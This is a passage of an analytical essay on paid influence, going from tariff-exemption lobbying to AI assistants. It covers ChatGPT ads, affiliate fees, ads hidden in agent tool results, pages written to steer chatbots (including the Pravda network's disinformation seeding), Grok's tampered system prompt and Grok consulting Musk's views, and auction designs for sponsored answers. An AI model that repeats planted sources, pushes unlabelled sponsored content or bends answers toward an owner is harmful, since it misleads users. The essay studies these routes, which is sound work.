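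The official criteria also mattered, but the study's figures on them are puzzling. Fotak and colleagues estimate that products on a list linked to China's industrial plans were 67 percentage points less likely to get an exemption, and write that the office almost never approved them. Yet their averages show that such products made up 62 percent of approvals and 35 percent of rejections. The results for contributions are similar when this variable is left out, so the problem may not affect them.

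Another objection is that each exemption covered every importer of the product, so a favour to a Republican donor could also help a rival that gave to Democrats. The results held when Fotak and colleagues dropped products for which several companies had applied.

*The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan, 2025) gives a more favourable account of lobbying over the same tariffs. Across about 52,000 applications for exemptions, those from corporate groups that had lobbied were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The office also approved more applications for products that came mainly from China and fewer for products that buyers could easily replace, as it should have if it was trying to limit harm. Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied, 89 got no exemptions. Lobbyists charge whether they win or lose, whereas in a menu auction these groups would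 have paid nothing for exemptions they did not get.

In Yan's model, lobbying helps a small, overworked office identify the products on which tariffs do the most harm. The government also sets lower tariffs because it expects high ones to make companies spend more on lobbying. Together, these effects cut the welfare loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent. But the model assumes that lobbying provides information and doesn't change how much weight the government gives each group, so the 18 percent can't be evidence against favouritism. Yan's comparison also leaves out campaign contributions and differences between states, where Fotak and colleagues found the effect of lobbying hardest to determine.

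Both studies cover one administration's programme. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Fotak and co-authors say they were just then obtaining data on the few exemptions handled under President Biden. The effects may also differ under the tariffs introduced since 2025. Frieden and Lake's *The New Political Economy of U.S. Trade* (2026) describes these tariffs as a break with more than 200 years of American trade policy and counts coercive bargaining among their aims. If a government uses tariffs as threats, it may exchange exemptions for concessions that don't appear in any record of campaign contributions.

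### Different sellers need different safeguards

If an official sells decisions, an outsider can look for decisions that don't fit the evidence. The exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs may show the value of such checks. The Department of Commerce handled the applications, the public could comment on them, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues found no link between political spending and approval in 14,671 applications. Oversight may not fully explain this result, because the department approved almost 89 percent of those applications, which left much less for spending to change.

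Checking decisions works less well against an official who sells access, because each decision may be a sensible response to what the official heard, even if only one side got a hearing. A useful safeguard would be to publish who got meetings and seek out the people who didn't. The International Trade Commission's survey does some of this by asking firms for objections they might never have paid a lobbyist to deliver. Banning lobbying altogether could make decisions worse if, as Yan argues, officials learn something from it.

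The same distinction applies to an AI assistant. A provider could let a sponsor pay for a particular answer, or pay to have its material included in what the assistant reads before answering. In the second case, the assistant might weigh everything it reads fairly and still favour the sponsor. A promise that payments do not change the answers would therefore have to cover both what the assistant reads and how it uses that material.

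## What can a sponsor buy from an AI assistant today?

A sponsor can buy a labelled ad below an answer in ChatGPT, at a price set by auction. OpenAI has promised that ads will not change the answers. But sponsors can also reach assistants without going through the provider, by paying the people who make the tools that assistants use or by publishing web pages for assistants to find and repeat.

These routes differ in what the sponsor gets and in who collects the money.

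| What the sponsor gets | Example | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| A place beside the answer | A labelled ad below a ChatGPT reply | The provider |
| A share in the action taken | A commission link in the results of a shopping tool | The provider or the tool's operator |
| The sources behind the answer | Web pages written for assistants to repeat | Consultants and publishers |
| The answer itself | A government contract that requires politically neutral replies | The provider |

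### A place beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads go to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that Fortune (2026) puts at $8 a month. People on the more expensive plans don't see ads, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Each ad appears below ChatGPT's reply and includes the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link.

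The business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of advertisers and $1 billion in annualized revenue by 31 August. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT every week, that is less than $1 per user per year. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

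At first OpenAI charged for views, at a launch price of $60 per thousand according to AdExchanger. Phillip Thune, whose company Adthena tracks AI search for large brands, told AdExchanger that most of the clients OpenAI approached declined. They thought the price was high and had no data on how well chatbot ads worked, and Thune said OpenAI gave no assurances about when and where the ads would appear. By late March, one of OpenAI's partners was offering views for as little as $15 per thousand, according to a leaked sales document reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

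In May OpenAI let advertisers pay per click instead. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) also announced a website where any business could sign up, set a budget and place bids, although OpenAI was still letting them in gradually. An advertiser now sets the most it will pay for a click, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting at $3 to $5. OpenAI chooses among the ads with what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction.

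In a typical auction of this kind, the seller multiplies each bid by the probability that the user will click. Suppose two shoe companies want the ad space below a question about running shoes. The first bids $5 per click and has a 1 percent chance of a click, so showing its ad is worth 5 cents on average. The second bids $3 and has a 2 percent chance, so its ad is worth 6 cents and wins. The second company pays $2.50 per click, just enough to match the first company's 5 cents.

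The losing company pays nothing but raises the winner's price, as the car lobby did in the steel example. Unlike the car lobby, it can bid only to have its own ad shown. It can't offer money for a reply that praises its shoes or for a reply with no shoe ad at all, so the auction is much narrower than a menu auction.

Users' interests affect this auction through the relevance weight, because an ad that few people want needs a higher bid to win. A company that cared only about money would also weight bids this way, since it earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. So although the weight resembles the minister's concern for the public, we can't infer from the auction's design how much OpenAI cares about its users.

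### How an ad finds its conversation

EconoTimes summarises OpenAI's October 2026 account of the system. Software first turns the conversation into search queries and looks for ads that might match. A language model trained for the purpose then reads the conversation and selects candidate ads. Further checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or have used up their budget. An auction tool, not the language model, determines which ad gets the place and at what price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

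Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation they want to appear in, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee those placements. They see only totals such as views and clicks, not the conversations. They also give up some control of their message. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can change headlines, resize images and translate text to make an ad more relevant.

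In an audit using 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts, Emma Lurie and three colleagues found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

In September OpenAI started testing ads that let users who click them start a conversation inside ChatGPT with a "Sponsored Agent", an AI system that represents the business. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is labelled and separate from both ChatGPT's own answers and the original chat. Only selected American advertisers had access at that point.

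A person who has just asked ChatGPT whether a mortgage is a good deal could then continue the discussion with a bank's agent in the same app. The promise about ChatGPT's answers doesn't apply to what the bank's agent says. Users may or may not distinguish between the two as OpenAI does.

### Can anyone check that the answers are independent?

OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and lists this among the things that "will always remain true". Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI runs its ad services on separate models and code, so a fault in the ad system doesn't delay a reply.

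Outsiders can confirm some of this. AI Beat (2026) reports that someone traced the data ChatGPT sends to a web browser and found that ads arrive as separate items, interspersed with the pieces of the reply. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit of chatbot ads, which found that ChatGPT places ads below the text and separate from it. These checks show where the ads appear, but they can't show why ChatGPT recommended one brand of shoe over another.

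A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times before and after a company starts to advertise. More frequent recommendations of the company would be a reason for suspicion, although a better product or good reviews could also explain them. Comparing accounts that have ads with accounts that don't would avoid that problem, but it would miss any favouritism built into the model that everyone uses.

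Some forms of influence wouldn't favour any particular sponsor. A provider that earns money from ads has a reason to steer conversations towards things people can buy. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* bases that figure on more than 401,000 prompts run in May and June 2026. Evertune is a brand-tracking company and chose 12 categories of prompts, so the rate across all conversations may well be lower. If commercial questions bring in more ads, an assistant could raise its provider's revenue by mentioning products more often, without knowing who was advertising.

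OpenAI has changed other advertising rules quickly. In February it kept ads out of conversations about sensitive topics such as health and politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four rule changes since March. This may not have broken the February commitment, which covered the conversations where ads could appear rather than the products they could promote, but it shows that a provider can change its own rules within months.

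OpenAI chose to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's replies. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* relays a December 2025 report that OpenAI was considering ads within replies as well as alongside them.

### What other providers have said

At the start of 2026, Google sold ads around some of its AI answers but not others. It put ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). In January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise not to run them.

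Microsoft has sold ads in Copilot, formerly called Bing Chat, since 2023. Its advertising division said in 2024 that the ads would appear below the answer, with a line connecting them to the conversation. Amazon told advertisers the same year that their ads might appear in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and that Rufus might write text to go with them. In both cases, the company's own AI helps present the ad, as it does at OpenAI.

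Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A sponsor can benefit from this without appearing in the conversation. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might see ads for boots later without realizing the two are connected.

Elon Musk went further than the others in August 2025, when he told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the assistant from his company xAI. A paid suggestion is much closer to a paid answer than an ad below the answer is. Musk argued, perhaps correctly, that the best time to advertise a solution is when someone is trying to solve the problem.

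In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic ruled out ads in its assistant, Claude. It said that Claude would carry no sponsored links or product placements that users hadn't asked for, and that advertisers would not influence its replies. AI News contrasts this "ad-free stance" with OpenAI's ad tests. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so forgoing ads costs it less than it would cost a company that supports hundreds of millions of free users.

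### A share in what the assistant does

A company can also earn money when a user buys something through its assistant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said before ChatGPT had ads that he would prefer this to traditional advertising. In an interview quoted by DesignRush, he suggested that OpenAI might charge "like a 2% affiliate fee" on purchases through its research tool, while never taking money to change what the tool recommends.

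If every shop paid the same 2 percent, OpenAI would have no reason to prefer one shop to another at a given price. But it would earn $20 on a $1,000 laptop, $10 on a $500 laptop and nothing if it advised the user to keep their old laptop. If only some shops paid, it would also have a reason to favour those shops.

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from certain shops without leaving ChatGPT. The shops paid OpenAI a fee on each sale. OpenAI said that it didn't favour these products in its results, but that when several shops sold the same product, it took into account whether each shop offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI presented this as a convenience for users, and it may have been, but it also gave paying shops an advantage over those that didn't pay. OpenAI later scaled the feature back.

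The operators of outside tools can collect the commission too. Many assistants now use such tools, for example to search for hotels or compare prices, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant sends a request to the tool's server, reads the results and writes a reply to the user. The server's operator can put an ad or a commission link in the results. The user sees only the assistant's reply, which may leave out a "sponsored" label.

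Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common this was in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 of these accepted a connection without a password and returned a list of tools. They sent made-up requests to the tools that only look things up, and used language models to check the results for ads. They also read the code of 122,656 downloadable packages, which run on the user's own computer.

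| | Result |
|---|---|
| Open servers with any evidence of ads | 579 (0.57%) |
| Servers that returned ads during the test | 226 |
| Downloadable packages that serve ads | 52 (0.04%) |
| Ads with an explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Ads with none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for | 42.2% |
| Ad links that hide where they lead | 64.9% |

Ads in tools are therefore rare, but most of those that exist are poorly labelled. Operators had inserted ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers, usually as commission links. The researchers also found 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents, but only 10 servers mentioned one in their descriptions, so the networks seem to have few customers so far.

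The ads vary with what the user wants. When the researchers added words such as "buy" and "online" to a request without changing its subject, the results changed almost as much as when they changed the subject, but the labelling stayed the same. A person who is ready to spend money may therefore get different links from one who is only curious, without a clearer warning.

These figures probably understate the amount of advertising, because another 159,724 servers required a login. They also don't measure how many people use each tool, and one popular shopping service could reach more users than thousands of abandoned servers. The study didn't test what assistants do with the ads they receive, so assistants might filter out many of them.

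A provider that keeps its own promise could still pass on a paid recommendation from someone else's tool. The provider would receive no money and might not know that anyone was paid.

### The sources behind the answer

When an assistant searches the web before it answers, a sponsor can try to supply the pages it finds. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the practice of designing pages to rank well in search results. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) tested ways of rewriting a page that an AI search engine was already using as a source. Adding statistics, quotations and citations made the page up to 40 percent more prominent in the answer.

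Much of this is ordinary publicity, and a page with better evidence may deserve more attention. But competitors can all hire the same consultants, and if they do, their efforts may largely cancel out, like those of the hat and shoe lobbies. The provider gains nothing from this contest because the money goes to the consultants.

Governments have started to use the same method. American law requires people who do publicity work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts. In September 2025 the magazine Responsible Statecraft reported on a filing by Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager, Brad Parscale. The firm had a $6 million contract to work for Israel. It was to produce social media content aimed at young people, along with websites and other material meant to affect how chatbots such as ChatGPT framed their replies.

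The filing is good evidence that a government was willing to pay for such an effect, but not that the firm achieved one. Publicity firms have a strong incentive to promise clients influence over the newest medium. Most campaigns of this kind would leave no such record, because a domestic interest group that publishes pages for chatbots to find doesn't have to register as a foreign agent.

Researchers know more about the results of a Russian campaign, although they disagree about them. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages but have few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that AI models were the intended audience.

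In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of the replies repeated disinformation. They also found that 8 percent referred to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered.

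The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about falsehoods that the network was known to promote, and there may have been few other sources on some of them. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots drew on the network's articles because other sources were scarce, not because the network had published so many. If so, a sponsor would get the most for its money on obscure subjects. It would find it hard to change what an assistant tells people about a famous car brand, but easier to shape its answer about a small company or a local planning dispute.

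This route works much like the firms' objections in the tariff suspension programme, except that legislators knew which firm had objected, while an assistant may have no information about who paid for a web page.

### The answer itself

None of these providers publishes a price for changing what its assistant says on a subject, but a provider's owner doesn't need to buy the change. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the cause was an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant reads before every conversation), which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. That single edit changed what Grok told people all over the world, and users noticed only because the result was so clumsy.

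Two months later, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when someone asked for the model's view, it reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. The company then changed the instructions. By this account, nobody had ordered Grok to agree with its owner, so a ban on payments or secret instructions wouldn't have prevented this behavior.

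Governments can simply issue commands. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The United States has used its purchasing power instead. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If a supplier breaks these terms, the government can charge it for the cost of removing its model.

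This resembles a contribution schedule more closely than any of the ads do, because the government offers money for one kind of answer and withholds it for another. But the offer covers only the models that government agencies use, so a provider could build a separate version for them and leave everyone else's assistant unchanged. Whether it does so depends partly on the cost of a second version and partly on what other customers would pay for different answers.

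## How would an auction over the answer itself work?

In the published designs, advertisers' bids change the probability that an assistant writes a particular word, gives a particular answer or includes a particular ad. Most set payments so that advertisers do best by bidding honestly. The papers that propose the designs report demonstrations and simulations.

A language model writes one word at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

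### Bidding on each word

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction for each word of an ad. (Strictly, it is for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.) Every advertiser supplies its own language model, which shows what the advertiser would like to write, and a single bid. The auction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids:

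probability of a word = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

Here bᵢ is advertiser i's bid and pᵢ is the probability that its model gives the word.

Suppose an airline and a resort share an ad for Hawaii, and the next word will be either "fly" or "stay". The airline's model gives "fly" a probability of 90 percent, and the resort's gives it 10 percent. The resort bids 1 cent.

| Airline's bid | Chance of "fly" | Airline's average payment |
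|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 10% | 0 cents |
| 1 cent | 50% | 0.15 cents |
| 3 cents | 70% | 0.51 cents |
| 9 cents | 82% | 1.12 cents |

An advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have produced the word it got. Say the airline bids 3 cents. The computer then draws a number between 0 and 100 and writes "fly" if the number is below 70. If it draws 5, the airline pays nothing, because the computer would have written "fly" even with a bid of zero. If it draws 50, the airline pays 1 cent, because that bid would have been just enough. If it draws 85, the ad says "stay" and the airline pays nothing. The resort also pays, about 0.09 cents on average, because its bid raises the chance of "stay" from 10 to 30 percent.

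These payments make sense only if a higher bid always helps the bidder. Dütting and colleagues call a blending rule monotone if raising a bid never moves any word's probability away from or past the probability in the bidder's own model. They use this strict definition because a model shows only what its owner likes best. If the airline's model gives a word 60 percent, we can't tell whether the airline would prefer 50 or 80 percent, but 70 is clearly better for it than 80.

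They prove that the condition follows from two modest requirements. A bidder must always pay more for a better result, and its ranking of two bids must stay the same when rivals change their bids. Any auction that meets both is equivalent to one with a monotone rule.

Unlike the weighted average, the other natural method of averaging the logarithms of the probabilities isn't monotone. Suppose one advertiser's model gives three words probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and another's gives them 50, 10 and 40 percent. With equal bids, the logarithmic method gives the first word a probability of 56 percent, even though both advertisers want it to be 50 percent.

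Dütting and colleagues tried the auction on a modified version of Bard, Google's assistant at the time, with ads for the fictional Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. The weighted average produced a joint ad when the airline's share of the total bid was between 40 and 75 percent, and an ad for the resort alone when the airline's share was 25 percent. The method worked less well for competing brands. When Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel made roughly equal bids, the ads promoted a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was an advertiser.

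In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) object that advertisers care about whole messages, not single words. An airline might pay for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next word, which should have been its name. A later "not" could also reverse the meaning of the words it had paid for.

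They also point out that an advertiser could supply a dishonest model. Dütting and colleagues think advertisers would struggle to do this usefully, because nobody can easily tell how changing one word's probability will affect a whole text. But in the example, the airline could simply supply a model that always wrote "fly". A bid of 3 cents would then raise the chance of "fly" to 77.5 percent instead of 70, closer to the 90 percent it really wants.

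Users play no part in this auction. This matters less when the auction fills a space already set aside for advertising, as intended, than it would if a provider used the same method to write the answer.

### Bidding on whole answers

Soumalias and colleagues propose an auction called MOSAIC, in which advertisers put a value on complete answers. A model first writes several candidates, and each advertiser reports what each candidate is worth to it. The auction adds up the reports and draws one answer at random, using these probabilities:

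probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the reference model × exp(total reported value / τ)

The reference model is the assistant as it would be without advertisers. The provider chooses τ (tau), and a higher τ keeps answers closer to the reference model. With enough candidates, this rule maximises the advertisers' total expected value minus τ times the distance from the reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

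For example, suppose someone asks how to learn the guitar, and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers. One answer recommends a company's online lessons and is worth 1 cent to that company. The other mentions no company and is worth nothing to it. No other advertiser is bidding, and τ is 1 cent.

| Value the company reports | Chance of its preferred answer | Average payment | Average gain after payment |
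|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 50% | 0 cents | 0.50 cents |
| 1 cent (the truth) | 73% | 0.11 cents | 0.62 cents |
| 2 cents | 88% | 0.33 cents | 0.55 cents |

The company does best by reporting honestly. If it exaggerates, it gets its preferred answer more often, but the extra influence costs more than it is worth. When an advertiser reports honestly, its average payment is τ times the distance between the answer probabilities with and without its report. An advertiser whose report changes nothing therefore pays nothing, while one with no rivals still pays for moving the assistant away from the reference model. If τ were 5 cents, the honest report would raise the chance of the preferred answer to only 55 percent.

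An ordinary assistant rarely names a brand, so its candidate answers would give advertisers little to choose between. Soumalias and colleagues therefore generate the candidates with a version of the model that is given information about the advertisers. To correct for this, the auction gives less weight to answers that this version is more likely to write than the reference model is.

The researchers tested MOSAIC on 50 questions using Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, with two invented advertisers for each question. With twenty candidate answers, it came close to the estimated ideal and used about as much computing as five ordinary answers. When the reference model wrote the candidates itself, the advertisers gained nothing from the auction.

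A small measured distance from the reference model doesn't make an answer honest, because a false claim can sound very much like something that model would write. In one sample answer about how to learn an instrument online, the assistant recommended MusicMastery for lessons and InstaTune for "apps, software, and games". Soumalias and colleagues had described InstaTune only as a seller of musical instruments and learning aids, so the assistant apparently made up the software. The answer doesn't mark either recommendation as an ad.

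Advertisers can't protect themselves by staying out of the auction. If a music school doesn't bid, the assistant may recommend its rival, just as carmakers without a lobby still pay the steel tariff. Soumalias and colleagues explain that they can't guarantee every advertiser will benefit without giving up honest reporting or the ideal choice of answer. They guarantee only that an advertiser doesn't expect to lose if none of the candidate answers harms it.

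### Protecting the answer from the ads

Several designs from 2026 try to limit the damage that ads do to an answer. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, make ads compete with material that nobody has paid for, such as a Wikipedia page. Before each sentence, the auction chooses either an ad or the unpaid material for the assistant to work from. An ad can compete only if its bid per click reaches a minimum:

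minimum bid = value of the unpaid material / relevance of the ad

In one test, a user asked what to visit in Hawaii, and five invented companies wanted to advertise. For the first sentence, Han and Dai's formula gave the unpaid material a value of about 1.67. SunWing Airlines and the lodging company TropicStay each bid 3 and qualified. The skin-care brand NovaSkin bid 2 and had a relevance score of 0.49, so it would have needed to bid about 3.4 to qualify. The auction chooses randomly among the material that qualifies, with better odds for higher bids and greater relevance. As in MOSAIC, the payments make honest bidding the best strategy.

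Han and Dai compared three versions of their design with an earlier auction by Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), which puts an ad in every sentence. The table gives the averages for three-sentence answers, with the earlier auction's results in brackets. The last column is the product of the other two, so it is approximate. Revenue is in arbitrary units.

| Version | Revenue per ad | Ads per answer | Revenue per answer |
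|---|---|---|---|
| Ads can repeat | 1.64 (1.13) | 2.15 (3) | 3.5 (3.4) |
| Ads can't repeat | 1.63 (1.06) | 1.67 (3) | 2.7 (3.2) |
| Auction picks all the ads at once | 1.07 (0.88) | 2 (3) | 2.1 (2.6) |

Han and Dai emphasise revenue per ad, which rose in every version. But a provider cares about its total revenue, which fell by about 14 percent when ads couldn't repeat and by about 19 percent when the auction picked them all at once. When ads could repeat, the provider got the improvement without losing total revenue, at least in this test.

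The answers did improve by the measures Han and Dai used. Bids had much less effect on the choice of material, and the answers were closer in meaning to ones written without ads. That similarity is only a rough guide to whether an answer is useful. In a sample answer from the new auction, the first two sentences still promoted advertisers, and only the third and last, which suggested the Iolani Palace and the Bishop Museum, did not.

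In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an auction that doesn't change the wording of the answer. The assistant writes its answer first, and the auction then places marked, pre-written ads between sentences. The provider can check the ads in advance, which avoids the problem of a model making up product features.

Advertisers bid on broad subjects, such as hotels or flights, and never see the conversation. Software estimates how well each subject fits each gap. Suppose a hotel chain bids $2 on hotels, an airline bids $3 on flights, and the software estimates that a reader at a certain gap is 80 percent likely to be thinking about hotels and 20 percent likely to be thinking about flights. The hotel ad is worth $1.60 there and the airline ad $0.60. If there is room for only one ad, the hotel chain gets the gap and pays $0.60, the value the airline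 loses by not getting it.

Broad subjects make the auction quick. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps, an ordinary laptop settled it in about 1.25 seconds. Broad subjects also make the auction less exact. An airline that sells cheap seats would pay more to reach a family on a budget than a business traveller, but it makes the same bid for both. Xu and colleagues show that an advertiser can then gain by bidding dishonestly, but the gain shrinks as the subjects become narrower and the software more accurate.

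This auction counts the interests of the advertisers and the provider but not those of the user. The provider also fixes the number of ads in advance, so the auction has to insert that many even when none fit. Han and Dai's minimum bid allows an answer with no ads. The 48 people Xu and colleagues recruited in China and surveyed in April 2025 would probably have preferred that, since 65 percent of them called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable.

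Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, include the user's satisfaction in the total that the auction maximises. Their example is an assistant in a food court. Each restaurant has a strength setting, from leaving it out of the answer to promoting it heavily. When someone asks for something spicy and quick, a low setting produces an answer that names a Thai restaurant and a Sichuan one. A high setting produces a sales pitch that tells the user they will regret missing the Thai restaurant's curry. The pitch may be worth more to the restaurant, but if it annoys the user enough, the total falls and the auction rejects it.

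Trying every combination of settings would take a lot of computation, since five restaurants with four settings each already give 1,024 combinations. The provider tests combinations in advance and saves computation by using only the beginnings of answers to rule out the weaker ones. It keeps the best combination for the next hour or day. Each restaurant pays for the cost it imposes on the others.

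AI models represent the restaurants and the user, and estimate what each answer is worth to them. The restaurants have marketing staff to help train their models, but users have no one to help train theirs. If the provider underestimates how much sales talk annoys people, the auction will select answers with too much of it, and the result will still appear to be the best one for everyone.

### A common agency inside the model

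*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies common agency to a language model. In its method, CAGE, the language model is the agent, and the principals are training objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless, rather than companies. A separate model scores possible next words for each objective. The payments are numbers inside the computer, not money. The user decides how much weight each objective gets. CAGE steers a finished model as it writes, without retraining it.

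Before each word, principal j has a score qʲ for every candidate word, and the user has given its objective a weight wʲ. The principal offers the model an incentive yʲ for each word, which can't be less than zero or more than wʲqʲ. The model adds up the incentives from all the principals to get a total, Y, for each word. It then chooses the probabilities π that maximise

π·Y − τ × KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the average incentive the model receives. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the probabilities of the base model (the language model before any steering). The model's best response is to make each word's probability proportional to its base probability times exp(Y/τ). MOSAIC uses the same formula for whole answers, with advertisers' reported values in place of the incentives. The mathematics would therefore be the same if the scores came from a sponsor instead of a safety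 objective.

Each principal chooses its incentives to maximise

π·(wʲqʲ − yʲ)

Each principal tries to maximize the average weighted score of the words under its objective, minus the average incentive it pays. Like a lobby, it wants to get its way while paying as little as possible. A program works out each principal's best offers given the others' offers, and repeats this until the offers stop changing.

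In a made-up example, several principals want the same word. The base model is equally likely to write that word or one other, and τ is 0.1. The word they want has a total weighted score of 1, split equally among the principals, and the other word has a score of zero.

| Number of principals sharing the total score | Chance of the word they want |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 or more | 50% |

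The principals free-ride on one another, like Olson's farmers, because each pays the full cost of its own offer but gets only a share of the benefit. With five or more principals, nobody offers anything and the base model's probabilities don't change.

A menu auction wouldn't have this problem if the principals could make truthful offers for every possible set of probabilities. The chance of the word they want would then be almost 100 percent, however many of them shared the score. CAGE lets them pay only for the word that comes out, which makes it more like the model in Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency*, where principals pay for outcomes.

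Chen and colleagues state a more general result. They say that the equilibrium gives the highest possible value of

user's weighted score − J × τ × KL(π, π₀) − J × c(π)

where J is the number of principals and c(π) is a penalty for making any word much less likely than it is in the base model. Both penalties increase with J, so for a given total score, more principals hold the output closer to the base model.

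The exact formula looks wrong because the proof treats one quantity as constant, although it depends on the probabilities the model chooses. With two principals in the example above, the formula gives a 75 percent chance of the preferred word, while solving the game directly gives 77 percent. In this example, only the penalty c(π) should grow with J. Adding principals still keeps the output closer to the base model, but less strongly than the formula implies.

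Chen and colleagues see this pull towards the base model as a safeguard against the output collapsing into a few favoured responses. It would be less welcome if the base model tended to give bad responses. If a provider divided safety into many narrow objectives, the bidder for each might rely on the others to bid for safety.

In tests with Alpaca-7B, an older open model, CAGE offered a better range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than the three methods Chen and colleagues compared it with. It scored 261 on a standard measure of this range, while the best alternative scored 114. In another test, which added humour as a third objective, CAGE only narrowly beat the one rival method, by 7.26 to 7.17. These tests show that CAGE can balance objectives, but not how real sponsors would bid.

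### How close are these designs to a menu auction?

The designs differ from a menu auction in what the principals can bid on, what they pay and whose interests count.

| Design | What principals put a value on | What each principal pays | What the design tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu auction | Every possible decision | Its offer for the decision taken | In a truthful equilibrium, the principals' benefits minus the agent's cost |
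| Word-by-word auction (Dütting and colleagues) | Influence over each word | The smallest bid that would have produced the word | Closeness to the bidders' own models, weighted by their bids |
| MOSAIC (Soumalias and colleagues) | Each candidate answer | A charge for how far it moves the answer | Advertisers' value, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model |
| Minimum-bid auction (Han and Dai) | A click on its own ad | A price per click that rewards honest bids | Advertisers' value plus the value of unpaid material |
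| Marked ads (Xu and colleagues) | Subjects near its own ad | The value other advertisers lose | Advertisers' value |
| Strength settings (Liu and colleagues) | Each possible answer | The cost it imposes on others | Advertisers' value plus an estimate of the user's |
| CAGE (Chen and colleagues) | Each possible next word | Its own incentive for the word, with no money involved | The user's weighted score, minus penalties for leaving the base model |

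Among the designs that involve money, MOSAIC is the closest to a menu auction. An advertiser reports a value for every candidate answer, so it can bid against one that praises its rival, as the car lobby bid against the steel tariff. In the auctions that Han and Dai and Xu and colleagues propose, an advertiser can bid only for its own ad, as in ChatGPT's auction for the space below an answer.

The payments differ more. Bidders in a menu auction gain by offering less than an outcome is worth to them, but MOSAIC and the 2026 advertising designs charge less than the reported value, so advertisers have little or no reason to hide what an answer is worth to them. A provider that ran one of these auctions would learn a great deal about how much each company would pay to change the assistant's answers.

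"Efficient" means something different in each design, because each maximises a different total. The marked-ad auction can be efficient even if every user dislikes the ads. The advertising designs that do take users into account do so through a number that the provider controls, which may be τ, the value of unpaid material or an estimate of satisfaction. This number plays the same role as the minister's concern for the public in the steel example. In CAGE, users set the weights themselves, so they have much more power than in any of the advertising designs.

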